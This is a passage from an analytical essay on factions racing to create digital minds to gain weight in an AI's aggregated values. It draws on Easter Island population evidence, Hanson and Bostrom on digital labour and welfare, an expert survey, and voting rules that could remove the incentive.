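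A second line of evidence is how many people the island could feed. Its farmers made rock gardens, adding stones to the soil to keep in moisture and nutrients. Earlier researchers had estimated from satellite images that these gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, enough on the most generous assumptions to feed about 16,000 people. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) used images that distinguish gardens from natural rock more reliably, and found only 0.76 square kilometres. It estimates that the island could support about 3,000 people, including those fed by fishing and other crops. That matches what early European visitors reported, so there may never have been a much larger population to collapse. The estimate of 3,000 is rough, because it includes a flat 50% allowance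 for other food and because modern building and farming have destroyed some gardens.

Three researchers worked on both the radiocarbon and the garden studies, so independent evidence is especially useful. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. A population that shrinks sharply loses genetic diversity, which leaves traces in its descendants' genomes. The team found signs of a very small population around the time people first settled the island, followed by steady growth. When they simulated a crash in the 1600s that left 10% to 50% of the population alive, the results didn't fit the genomes. Their method is less informative about milder declines and can't show how much damage people did to the environment.

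Together, this evidence makes a large collapse in the 1600s unlikely. The model's logic doesn't depend on what happened on Easter Island, and its equations produce a stable population under different parameter values. But the paper loses its main historical example, so the model shows only that a population race could ruin a society whose members choose rationally.

### From clans to digital minds

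Some of the model applies directly to factions that create digital minds. If an AI counts members, disagreement destroys nothing, so ω is zero and a faction's size matters as much as it can. If factions instead negotiate the AI's target, and a breakdown in the talks would badly harm everyone, they have less reason to build up their numbers first. The effect of extra workers also applies, since digital minds could earn money or build hardware, and minds that pay for themselves are easier to add.

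But a clan and a faction stop growing for different reasons. A clan stops when its members would lose more by dividing the crop among more people than they would gain from the clan's larger share. A faction's members don't have to divide a value target, so its growth is limited by the price of new minds or a lack of money or hardware. It may also give up against a large enough rival. With a stake of 100 and a price of 1 per unit, a faction's best size rises until its rival has 25 units and falls after that, whereas a clan in the solvable case always responds to more births in a rival clan by having more of its own.

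Digital factions could also grow much faster than clans. Clans growing by 41% every 20 years take about 40 years to double, but copying a digital mind might take hours. Suppose a faction has a million minds and enough hardware to run 64 million, and can double its numbers every five hours. It would fill its hardware in 30 hours. After that it could grow only as fast as it got more chips and electricity, unless the AI also counted minds that are stored but not running.

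Hardware could grow quickly as well. Living things double in days or less when they have enough food, and a fully automated economy with plenty of raw materials might double its equipment in months. At such rates, a slightly faster faction can soon hold most of the weight. Suppose two factions each start with one unit of members and keep all their hardware full, and that the hardware doubles every six months for one and every seven months for the other. After five years they have about 1,024 and 380 units, so the faster faction has 73% of their combined weight. After ten years it has 88%. In the solvable case the smaller clan catches up because it has more children, but nothing guarantees that a smaller faction can build hardware faster than a larger one. The original members' combined share of the weight also falls, from 100% to 0.14% after five years.

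Using hardware also does less lasting damage than overusing a forest. An overused forest loses its ability to regrow, but running more computers on solar power today doesn't reduce tomorrow's sunlight. A race would mostly tie up chips and power that people could have used for something else, though it might also burn fuel and use up the most accessible ores.

The clans bargain again in every generation, so one that falls behind can recover later. An AI might set its target only once. The stakes would then be higher, because a losing faction couldn't recover, but the race would end at the count, because minds created afterwards would have no weight. If running minds is expensive, a faction would do best to build hardware first and fill it with minds in the last hours before the count. Its rivals might see the computers being built without knowing what they were for, whereas a clan would have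 about 20 years to notice its neighbours' children. If the AI instead recalculated its target every few years, factions would have to keep their minds running or create them again for each count, and their situation would be closer to that of the clans on the island.

### When the resources have no owner

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes a race for resources that nobody owns yet. Colonists send small ships, which he calls seeds, to other stars. A seed that reaches an unoccupied star starts a colony, which grows and launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

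Suppose a colony could launch a thousand slow seeds, of which a hundred would survive. Some colonists could spend the same resources on fewer but faster seeds. They would leave fewer descendants, but those descendants would reach the next stars first. Others could then outpace them by giving up a little more growth for speed. This continues until, on average, only one of the seeds from a colony at the front of the wave survives to start another colony. By then, the colony has spent everything it could have used for a larger population or a better life on keeping its place. The result resembles the complete waste that Posner expected under free entry.

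In Hanson's model, however, the colonists leave vast resources unused across large regions, because those who fall behind the front are in a hurry to catch up and have little interest in slow projects. On the clans' island, by contrast, nobody can move on and a race can exhaust the resource.

The two models also explain the waste differently. The clans choose to have more children because it benefits them. Hanson's colonists may have many different aims, and most needn't want a race, but those who care about something other than speed don't stay at the front. This selection needs colonists with varied or changeable values, colonies free to act on them, and a lot of time. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonies make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work. With a few very long journeys instead, competition might favour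 other strategies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

A race to create minds before a fixed date would give selection less time, and a faction that tests its copies can prevent many unwanted changes, but selection between factions could still matter. Factions that spend all their hardware on growth will have more weight when the AI counts everyone than factions that spend part of it on art, research or comfortable lives, even if nearly everyone would have preferred the latter's way of living.

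Hanson's model also depends on an assumption about ownership that fits Earth poorly. Most chips and power stations have owners, and governments can usually enforce their claims, so a faction normally has to pay for what it uses. The model would fit better if factions could expand into space, where unclaimed material and sunlight might support far more minds than Earth could. In a 1998 email to Wei Dai, Hanson argued that colonists who got ahead of the colonization wave would be very hard to stop, because the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead. A head start gives a similar advantage when hardware keeps doubling. If two factions both double their hardware every six months and one starts a year earlier, it stays four times as large as the other unless the other grows faster.

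## How would the created minds fare?

If digital minds can have experiences, a race could create vast numbers of good or bad lives, or of minds that hardly live at all. Most writers on the subject picture digital workers, which companies copy because their labour is profitable. But a faction that wants more weight in the AI's values may keep creating minds long after copying stops being profitable.

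### Copying for wages

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when a population can grow faster than its output. Industrial economies have escaped this for two centuries because their output has grown faster than their populations. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could bring the problem back, because anyone with enough hardware could copy a mind quickly and exactly. A company would make another copy of a worker whenever the copy would earn more than it costs to run. Each copy would compete with existing workers, so wages would fall to a digital mind's subsistence level, which is just enough to pay for its hardware and energy. That may be far too little to support a human or an older, less efficient digital mind.

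Hanson has made a similar argument since the 1990s. In the growth model in his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, because computers do only a few jobs and make people more productive in the others. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a similar warning about any AI that could replace human workers in every task.

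Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Most live in virtual reality, work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and are temporary copies that last for one short task. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes some of Hanson's reasoning in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It). Skill would hardly raise an em's pay, because an employer could copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as a janitor. Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organize to keep wages up.

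Suppose a government tries to protect people with a basic income and can afford 10,000 dollars a year for each of its 100 million citizens. If 9.9 billion digital minds then became entitled to an equal share, everyone would get 100 dollars a year, which might keep a digital mind running but wouldn't feed a human for long. Shulman and Bostrom note that dividing the money so that everyone benefits equally wouldn't save the humans either, because the sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. A larger budget would help only until further copying of digital minds used it up.

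Companies would also have a reason to replace minds quickly. When a better version comes out, an owner can delete the old mind and start the new one on the same hardware, without waiting for it to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom think that applying today's software practices to minds could lead to enormous numbers of short lives. Many of these minds would be psychologically adult and could live for a very long time if somebody paid for the hardware. If dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived long, they would have a strong claim to more time.

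### Copying for weight

A company stops copying minds when another copy would not earn its upkeep. A faction can continue past that point, because its copies bring it more weight in the AI's values as well as wages. Suppose each unit of minds costs 1 to run until the AI counts its members, and all the units share equally in paid work worth 20 in total. Companies interested only in wages would stop at 20 units, when each unit earns exactly what it costs.

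Now suppose that two equal factions own the minds and have a stake of 100. If there are X units in total, one more unit earns 20/X in wages and brings its maker weight worth 50/X. The factions therefore keep copying until X reaches 70. Each unit then earns only about 0.29, and its maker pays the other 0.71. (For simplicity, this ignores the original members and assumes that each faction takes the going wage as given.)

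Most of these minds would be at risk. Once the AI has fixed its target, their makers gain nothing by continuing to pay for them, and wages alone would support only 20 of the 70 units. The AI might look after the rest, since it now serves their values too. But their makers could have designed them to accept deletion, as Shulman expects of emulations that care about a common cause, and the AI might then let them be deleted.

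Cheaper hardware wouldn't improve their lives either. In the contest model, two equal factions each grow to V/(4c) units, so if a mind costs a tenth as much, each faction makes ten times as many and spends about the same in total. A faction could instead keep spending the old amount on each mind and use the savings to improve the minds' lives. But if its rival used the savings to make more minds, the first faction would have only 9% of the weight.

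A faction that gave its created minds even modestly better lives would be at a disadvantage. Suppose two factions start with one unit each and have a stake of 100. Bare subsistence costs 1 per unit, and a decent life costs 1.5.

| Who pays for decent lives | A's share | B's share | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 26 | 26 |
| Only B | 60% | 40% | 37 | 17.5 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 26.5 | 26.5 |

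If only B provides decent lives for its minds, it loses about a third of its net payoff. If both factions do, they each grow to about 17 units instead of 25, and neither is worse off than when they provided bare subsistence. The factions could therefore provide decent lives without losing out if they all had to, but each would be tempted to provide less while the other kept to the higher standard. The table leaves out any value that a faction places on the minds' welfare, and a faction that cared enough would provide decent lives regardless of what its rival did.

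### How the counting rule shapes their lives

What a created mind experiences depends partly on what the AI requires to count it. If stored copies qualify without ever running, a faction can fill its drives with minds that feel nothing, and the harm to them is probably slight. If each copy needs an experience of its own, as in Dr. Evil's plan, the faction will make that experience as short as it can, with as little computation as it can. A trillion copies that each ran for a minute would together have about 1.9 million years of experience. The faction might not care whether that minute was pleasant, as long as it made each copy distinct.

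Requiring longer lives would reduce the number of minds. If the resources a mind uses are proportional to its running time, a rule that requires ten days instead of one makes each mind use ten times as much, so the factions create about a tenth as many. The total amount of experience stays roughly the same, but far fewer minds face deletion when the count is over.

Such a rule would need to specify how to measure time. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that experienced time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, a mind running at a thousandth of human speed would have less than nine hours of experience in a calendar year. A faction could therefore satisfy a one-year rule with very little computing, unless the rule required a year of experienced time.

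Minds that are never added to the list could suffer as well. Bostrom and Shulman also claim that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. An AI might reasonably count two identical copies as one member, but if they were in pain, there would still be twice as much pain. A faction that tests its copies' loyalty in staged situations, as Shulman suggests, might run and delete many versions before it finds one worth copying. Some of the most convincing tests would involve threats or pain.

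### Contentment by design

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a digital worker's happiness would depend on which mood made it most productive, because its owners could adjust its mood with the equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. He calls it a mistake to imagine working for years without a break and conclude that the digital worker would be miserable. The most productive mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case an economy of emulations could be close to paradise, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding errors.

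Bostrom doubts that we can infer much about how happy emulations would be from the fact that most people today say they are fairly happy. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it made people popular, and an employer might have no use for it. He imagines a worker running as fast as it can on a steep treadmill, with 49 years to go until its next break, which will be its death. He thinks nobody can rule this out, though he doesn't predict it.

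Caplan is more pessimistic than Hanson about how owners would treat ems. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that ems needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion or sickness, and that employers' rare use of pain today suggests it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and worked hard because they feared execution. This is a good objection where owners need skilled work from minds that can't leave, but it is less of a worry for minds that only have to be counted, because their makers have little to gain by frightening them into working harder.

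Contentment could also require almost no resources. Bostrom notes that virtual surroundings can require few, so emulations might work in mountaintop palaces or beside lagoons. If a maker can give a mind a good mood without using more resources, even slight concern for its welfare is enough reason to do so. A race mainly threatens the parts of a good life that do use resources, such as time or a larger and more capable mind.

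How the AI measures wishes could change this. CEV gives more weight to stronger wishes, so the AI must compare their strength across minds. If it used emotional intensity, a faction could gain influence by creating minds that were desperate for it to win and terrified it might lose. The AI could instead put everyone's preferences on a common scale, so that each mind had an equal say however strongly it felt. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that such methods may give a digital thermostat as much say as a complex mind, and thermostats would be very cheap to make.

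A faction could also create minds that agree to a bad life, a danger Bostrom and Shulman call "engineered consent to misery". They hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. But they don't consider consent a reliable safeguard, because a maker can engineer it and because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They want AIs to be likely to approve of having been created, but they also say we should try not to create minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.

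Such minds get some protection from idealization, in which the AI considers what a mind would want after much more thought. A mind that had agreed to misery might, after that thought, turn against the faction that made it. A maker worried about this would have a reason to give its minds lives they could endorse on reflection. The protection fails if a mind would stay devoted to the cause however much it thought, as a martyr might.

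Choosing a mind's values may be objectionable even if its life is pleasant. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with genetically engineering children to have particular desires, which many people would find more troubling than teaching them. They think digital minds differ because a programmer has to give them some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and because a well-designed mind needn't have suppressed desires that conflict with the chosen ones. These points help defend designing new minds to have some respect for the existing population, but they are a much weaker defense of a faction that chooses a mind's convictions in order to outweigh other people.

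### Hanson and Bostrom on life at subsistence

Hanson thinks poor digital minds could have lives worth living. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that evolution would favour uploads that value life even when it is hard or short. He expected their wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so everyone could be better off. In *The Age of Em*, he reassures readers that nearly all animals, most humans until a few centuries ago and a billion people today have lived near subsistence. Caplan replies on Econlib that this wouldn't comfort a middle-class parent whose child was going to be that poor. His reply shows that people want more for their children, but they can want this and still think a poor child's life is well worth having.

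In a recent essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson goes further and treats Malthusian competition as a benefit. He thinks the world's dominant culture is drifting into harmful habits because cultures vary too little and bad ones face too little pressure to change or disappear. He expects the population to start falling within a few decades and innovation to stall. He thinks digital minds that reproduce quickly and compete for work would restore that pressure. He therefore objects to people who want strong limits on all reproduction, and says that keeping digital minds under tight control looks a lot like slavery. In another post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he acknowledges that minds at subsistence could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did.

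This defence applies poorly to a race for weight. Hanson welcomes competition between minds that are free to try different jobs and ways of life and that have to support themselves. A faction would create minds that agree with it, pay for their upkeep and perhaps delete them after the count. These minds would have neither the time nor the freedom to adapt their cultures, and they would resemble the servile minds he objects to. His view that a hard, short life can be worth having still applies, provided the life contains something the mind living it values.

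Bostrom has long taken the opposite view of unregulated competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that it could gradually eliminate every kind of being we care about while producing intelligent and complex ones. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be global coordination to change which kinds of minds prosper. In the 2014 excerpt, he suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear because other ways of motivating an artificial mind work better. Competition might even produce workers that aren't conscious, which he thinks could remove almost all value from the future. He would like somebody to be able to intervene if things go badly, and minds whose lives become worse than death to have a way out.

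A race to gain weight in the AI's values could produce unconscious minds sooner than a labour market would. If the AI decides who counts by their behaviour or the structure of their software, and consciousness takes extra computing, factions will leave it out. These minds would not suffer, but they could then decide the future of everyone who is conscious.

### A vast population of barely good lives

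Whether such a race would be bad also depends on how we value creating new people. The total view ranks outcomes by total welfare, while the average view ranks them by welfare per person. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and creating happy people does not count in an outcome's favor.

Suppose eight billion people each have a welfare of 50, where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A race to create digital minds adds two trillion of them and uses so many resources that each original person's welfare falls to 40.

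| Outcome | Total welfare | Average welfare | Each original person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 400 billion | 50 | 50 |
| New minds at +1 | 2,320 billion | 1.2 | 40 |
| New minds at −1 | −1,680 billion | −0.8 | 40 |

The total view favours the race even if the new lives are barely good. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for this kind of result, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living can rank above a smaller, flourishing one. The average view opposes such a race, as does a strict person-affecting view applied only to people who exist beforehand.

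If the new lives are slightly bad, all three views oppose the race. But the strict person-affecting view does so only because the original people lose, and it is indifferent between the second and third rows. Many people find that hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the strict view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject it for such reasons. They describe asymmetric versions that count creating a bad life as a harm but don't count creating a good one as a benefit. On these versions, we should accept large losses to existing people to avoid creating vast numbers of miserable minds.

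Even a supporter of the total view has good reasons to dislike the race. A small mistake about how the new minds feel, such as expecting +1 when the truth is −1, would turn a very good outcome into a terrible one. Very short lives also contain little welfare, good or bad. The trillion one-minute copies would dominate a target that counted each mind equally, but together they would have only as much experience as about 24,000 people who each live for 80 years.

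A race also wouldn't use hardware in the way that is best on the total view. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could create "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. A faction would choose whichever minds gave it the most weight for its money, and these would have great lives only by coincidence. They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get the remaining 0.01%. On the total view, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Both sides would therefore lose a great deal if they spent those resources on a race.

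Once the new minds exist, how to treat them is a separate question from whether they should have been created. A person-affecting view would then give weight to their interests too. Someone who thought the race to create them was a disaster could consistently believe that they deserved good lives.

### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about the prospects for digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave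 probabilities or ratings and explained their reasons in writing.

The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate was a 20% chance that someone will create one by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then asked how quickly the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to have the same capacity for welfare as a given number of humans.

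| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 2 |
| 1 billion | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 10 |

Several participants thought that whoever made the first digital mind would already have enough computers to run many more. One estimated that a trillion minds, each using about as much computing as a human brain, would need 10²⁷ operations per second, and that this much computing might be available by then. But some expected much slower growth. Even leaving out those who answered "never", the mean estimate for reaching a trillion minds was almost 500 years.

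The participants were split over whether these minds would have good lives. Fifty-two of them rated the expected welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 roughly neutral. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% expected welfare to be negative overall. The median estimate was that only 10% of the minds' welfare would occur before deployment, though some participants feared that training could involve intense suffering.

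These forecasts may overstate the chance that digital minds are coming. Caviola and Saad recruited mainly through research groups and professional networks, and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The professional forecasters gave a median chance of only 15% for 2040, compared with about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, but there were only seven forecasters, too few to establish that the higher estimates are wrong.

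The survey was about digital minds in general, and the mild optimism it found about their welfare may not extend to minds that factions create to gain weight in the sum. Some participants were optimistic because happy minds might be more productive, stable or attractive to customers, but a mind that exists only to be counted has no customers and may never do any work. Pessimistic participants worried that designers would neglect welfare while optimizing for something else, and a race for weight would give factions a strong reason to do so.

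## Which membership rules remove the reason to add minds?

A membership rule removes the reason to add minds if adding one gives its maker no extra weight in the total. Closing the list of who counts does this, and so do some rules that let new minds join. But each of these rules excludes somebody with a reasonable claim to count, or gives the factions something else to fight over, such as a date or a quota.

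Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. The designers of an AI that gives every member equal weight have the same two options.

### Limits on creating minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on creating digital minds needn't come from prejudice against machines. They imagine people who could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Human societies would probably restrict this, because otherwise a few people would create enormous numbers of children they couldn't support and bankrupt the welfare system. If we would accept such limits on ourselves, it may be fair to put similar ones on digital minds that can reproduce as easily.

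They suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating it, or that the state might ration permits to reproduce. A bond would protect welfare budgets well, but it would do less to stop a race for weight. In the earlier example, two equal factions each start with one unit of members and compete for a stake of 100. When a new unit costs 1, they create 48 units between them. If a bond tripled that cost, they would create about 15 units and spend 44, compared with 48 without the bond. The cost would have to reach 25 per unit to remove both factions' reason to start. The bond would still lead to fewer minds, and they would live better because it would pay for their upkeep.

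### The rules in the two-faction example

Permits work like the caps and quotas in the table, which applies several rules to the same two factions on the assumption that both obey.

| Rule | New units | Total spent | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 48 | 48 | 26 |
| Closed at a past date | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Closed at a future date, with time to make 12 units each | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| Total cap of 8 new units, first come, first served | 8 | 44 | 28 |
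| Quota of 4 new units per faction | 8 | 8 | 46 |
| Makers share their own weight with new minds | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Members decide later, with a 20% chance of admission | 8 | 8 | 46 |

### Closing the list on a date

A list that closed on a past date is very hard to cheat, because nobody can go back and add members. But it excludes everyone who came into existence later, including human children. If the list closed in 2004, when Yudkowsky published CEV, and the AI counted its members in 2045, the list would leave out everyone under about 40, probably more than half of humanity.

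Designers could make an exception for human births. Factions might then compete by having children, but this would take decades. The designers would also have to define a human birth. In the discussion of the Dr. Evil story, one reader suggested counting only people conceived without technological help, which would exclude everyone conceived through IVF.

If the cutoff date for membership is in the future, factions keep the whole incentive to add minds until then. If each faction can make two units a month, six months' notice gives it time to make 12, half the number in the full race, and a year's notice gives it time to make all 24.

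Announcing the rule and closing the list on the same day prevents a rush only if nobody expected it. Suppose both factions think there is a 50% chance that the AI will count the minds they make now. Each then grows to 12.5 units instead of 25. They have a reason to start making minds unless they think the chance is 4% or less. Public debate about closing the list could therefore start a rush, unless people were confident that the cutoff date would be one that had already passed.

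### Caps and quotas

Under a total cap, the factions race to fill the places. In the table, the final membership is ten units, so each new place is worth 10 and costs 1 to fill, and the eight places together offer a profit of 72. If each faction gets places in proportion to what it spends on speed, two equal factions together spend half of that profit, or 36, on top of the 8 they pay for the minds. The cap cuts the number of new minds by five-sixths but total spending by only a twelfth. It also favours factions that already have the hardware and excludes anyone who comes into existence after the places run out.

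A quota for each faction removes the need to hurry. Both factions fill their four places, stay equal and spend only 8, although they would have done better with no places.

The difficulty with giving each faction a quota is deciding what counts as a faction. In the earlier example, a faction with 20 of 100 members and a quota of ten newcomers gets about 27% of the weight. If it first splits into four groups of five and each group claims its own quota, it ends up with 43%. Designers could prevent this by issuing one newcomer permit for every two existing members. But anyone who didn't use their permit would end up with a smaller share of the weight, and if people could sell permits, rich factions would buy them.

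The factions would also lobby over the quotas. They have as much at stake there as in the race, so they might waste as much money on it, although lobbying doesn't create minds that could suffer.

### Sharing weight with copies

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could copy themselves exactly, constitutions would change to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most voting clones. They mention one possible change, which is to make people share their own voting power with their copies.

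Two years before he wrote the Dr. Evil story, Wei Dai gave an example of the trick this would prevent. Three people are dividing a pie equally. One of them, Zaire, splits himself in two, collects a quarter of the pie for each half, and then merges again, ending up with half the pie. If his halves had to share his original third, splitting would gain him nothing. Likewise, Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would together have the weight of one person. Copying could even reduce his weight, because a copy that changed its mind would take part of his share with it.

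New designs are harder because they may have no obvious parent. The parent could be whoever paid for the mind, the engineers who designed it, or the people whose writing or brain scans were used. If minds without a parent got full weight, factions would make sure none of their minds had a parent. A stricter rule would give a new mind only the weight that an existing member agreed to give up. The total would then stay the same, so a faction couldn't gain by disguising a copy as a new design. Nor could it gain by creating minds through a company, since a company has no weight to share.

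This is probably the best of the rules that let new minds join, but it treats some of them harshly. A mind with no sponsor gets nothing, even if nobody made it to influence the AI. The rule would also be unpopular if it applied to human families. A couple with three children would split two shares among five people, while a childless couple would keep a full share each. If every couple in one family had four children and every couple in another had two, after ten generations each descendant in the first family would have about a thousandth as much weight as each descendant in the second.

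### Counting similar minds together

An AI could instead group minds by how similar they are, regardless of where they came from. Each group would count once, so Dr. Evil's copies would together count as little more than one person.

Counting each cluster of similar minds once also reduces the weight of ordinary people who resemble each other. Suppose 80 of 100 people share an outlook, and the other 20 belong to four groups of five, each with its own outlook. If each of the five clusters counts once, the majority's weight falls from 80% to 20%, and each small group's rises from 5% to 20%. A person in a small group then has 16 times as much weight as a person in the majority.

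A compromise is to weight each cluster by the square root of its size, which gives the majority 50% and each small group 12.5%. This also roughly halves spending on the race, as in the earlier example with R = 0.5. However, reducing the reward for manufactured agreement this way also reduces the weight of people who agree sincerely.

Clustering also gives factions a reason to create minds that differ in ways the factions don't care about. If the majority could pass itself off as 16 distinct groups of five, it would have 16 of 20 clusters and regain its 80% share. A faction could do the same with new minds by giving them different tastes and personalities but the same view on the contested question. The AI could prevent this by clustering minds only by their views on that question, but then everyone who agreed would belong to one cluster, and a large majority would count no more than a small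 minority.

Whether copies should count separately depends on the purpose of counting. In the podcast interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, who directs New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, contrasts two views of voting. If voting is meant to find the truth by collecting different perspectives, many minds that reason alike add little, but if it is meant to add up preferences, their similarity doesn't matter. CEV partly serves both purposes, because it uses idealization to correct people's mistakes but still gives more weight to wishes that many people share.

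### What voting theory proves about copies

Economists and computer scientists have studied how adding copies of a candidate affects elections. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), the economist Nicolaus Tideman recalls running for class treasurer as a boy. He also nominated his opponent's best friend, and won with 13 votes to the opponent's 12 and the friend's 11. He calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the set between any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a member of the set wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins.

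Ordinary plurality voting fails this test, as Tideman's own election shows. He proposed ranked pairs, which compares candidates two at a time and gives priority to the largest majorities. It passes the test in all but a small set of cases.

Tideman's result about copies of candidates doesn't remove the reason to add minds, because a proliferation race creates copies of voters. A thousand new voters can change the outcome under ranked pairs just as they can under plurality voting. Tideman's result would help if the AI treated whole value systems as candidates, because a faction couldn't gain by submitting a thousand slightly different versions of its own.

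*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, covers elections in which anyone can vote repeatedly under false names. Conitzer looks for rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. He proves that very few rules qualify, and that they barely respond to what voters want. The most responsive one draws two options at random and picks one of them if every voter prefers it to the other. Otherwise it chooses between them by coin toss. With only two options and eight billion voters, a single dissenter would be enough to leave the decision to a coin toss.

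*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) finds that a small cost per extra vote makes a big difference compared with free votes. With two options, the best rule that removes the reason to cast extra votes almost always picks the majority's choice once the electorate is large. As a simplified example, suppose a voter values winning at 100 and an extra vote costs 1. The rule gives each side a 50% chance when they are level, and each vote of lead raises the leader's chance by one percentage point. An extra vote is then worth at most 1 to the voter, which is no more than it costs. A lead of 50 votes makes victory certain, and the lead in a large electorate is usually bigger than that.

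This works much less well against groups whose members share the cost of extra votes, such as a faction that can make its supporters pay. If a million people each value winning at 100, together they will pay a million times as much as one of them would for the same change in the odds. In the illustration, each vote could then move the odds only a millionth as far, and certain victory would take a lead of 50 million. Wagman and Conitzer find that the best rule that withstands such groups picks the majority's choice much less reliably.

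These results apply when the AI can't tell a manufactured voter from any other. If it has a reliable record of who existed on a given date, or of who created whom, it can use a rule that responds to its members without rewarding new minds. Keeping such a record may be difficult, but no formula for counting votes removes the need for one.

### Letting the members decide later

Yudkowsky would start with existing humans and let them decide whether to admit anyone else. This fits Bostrom and Shulman's advice against making too many specific, permanent choices early. But factions would still have some reason to create minds now and argue for admitting them later. If wiser, kinder members would feel obliged to admit anyone with a good moral claim, a faction could create millions of deserving minds and rely on its rivals' decency. In the table, a 20% chance of success is enough for each faction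 to make four units.

If a simple majority can admit newcomers, a faction with 51 of 100 members could admit a thousand of its own minds and hold more than 95% of the weight. A unanimous vote would let one hostile member keep all newcomers out forever. Requiring each newcomer to take its weight from a sponsor avoids both problems, because the other members lose no weight and have less reason to object.

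Members can correct a wrongful exclusion later, but a trillion loyal newcomers could outvote any attempt to remove them. This is a good reason to start with a closed list, even for someone who thinks digital minds deserve full membership. The argument is less convincing if the excluded minds won't survive the wait, or if the existing members come to enjoy their privilege.

### Is any date fair?

Wei Dai objected to closed lists in the discussion of his story. If the AI used the population of the year 2000, it would favour groups that had grown quickly since 1900, and if it used that of 1900, it would favour groups that had grown before then. He asked why Dr. Evil's increase in numbers is less legitimate than those earlier gains.

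The choice of date could make a large difference. By United Nations estimates, Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and about an eighth in 2000, while Africa's share rose from about 8% to 13%. Governments could therefore argue as heatedly over the date as over quotas.

One reply is that an arbitrary date can still be worth having. Nothing important happens to people's judgment on their eighteenth birthday, but many countries set the voting age at eighteen because they need a line somewhere. This isn't a reason to choose one date over another, though.

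One of Wei Dai's readers suggested using the date CEV was first proposed as the cutoff. Before then, nobody could have had children or made copies to influence the result. This seems a good answer to the question about Dr. Evil, since the parents of 1950 weren't trying to outvote anyone in an AI's calculation. It also explains why a date around 2004 is less arbitrary than 1900 or some future date, though it doesn't prove that the population of 2004 was a fair sample of humanity.

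### Killing or converting members

A closed list also makes it more valuable to kill members, because new minds don't count and there are few other ways to change the proportions. Suppose a faction has 20 of 100 members and kills 30 members of other factions. Its share rises from 20% to 29%. Under an open rule, it could get the same increase by creating 12 minds instead.

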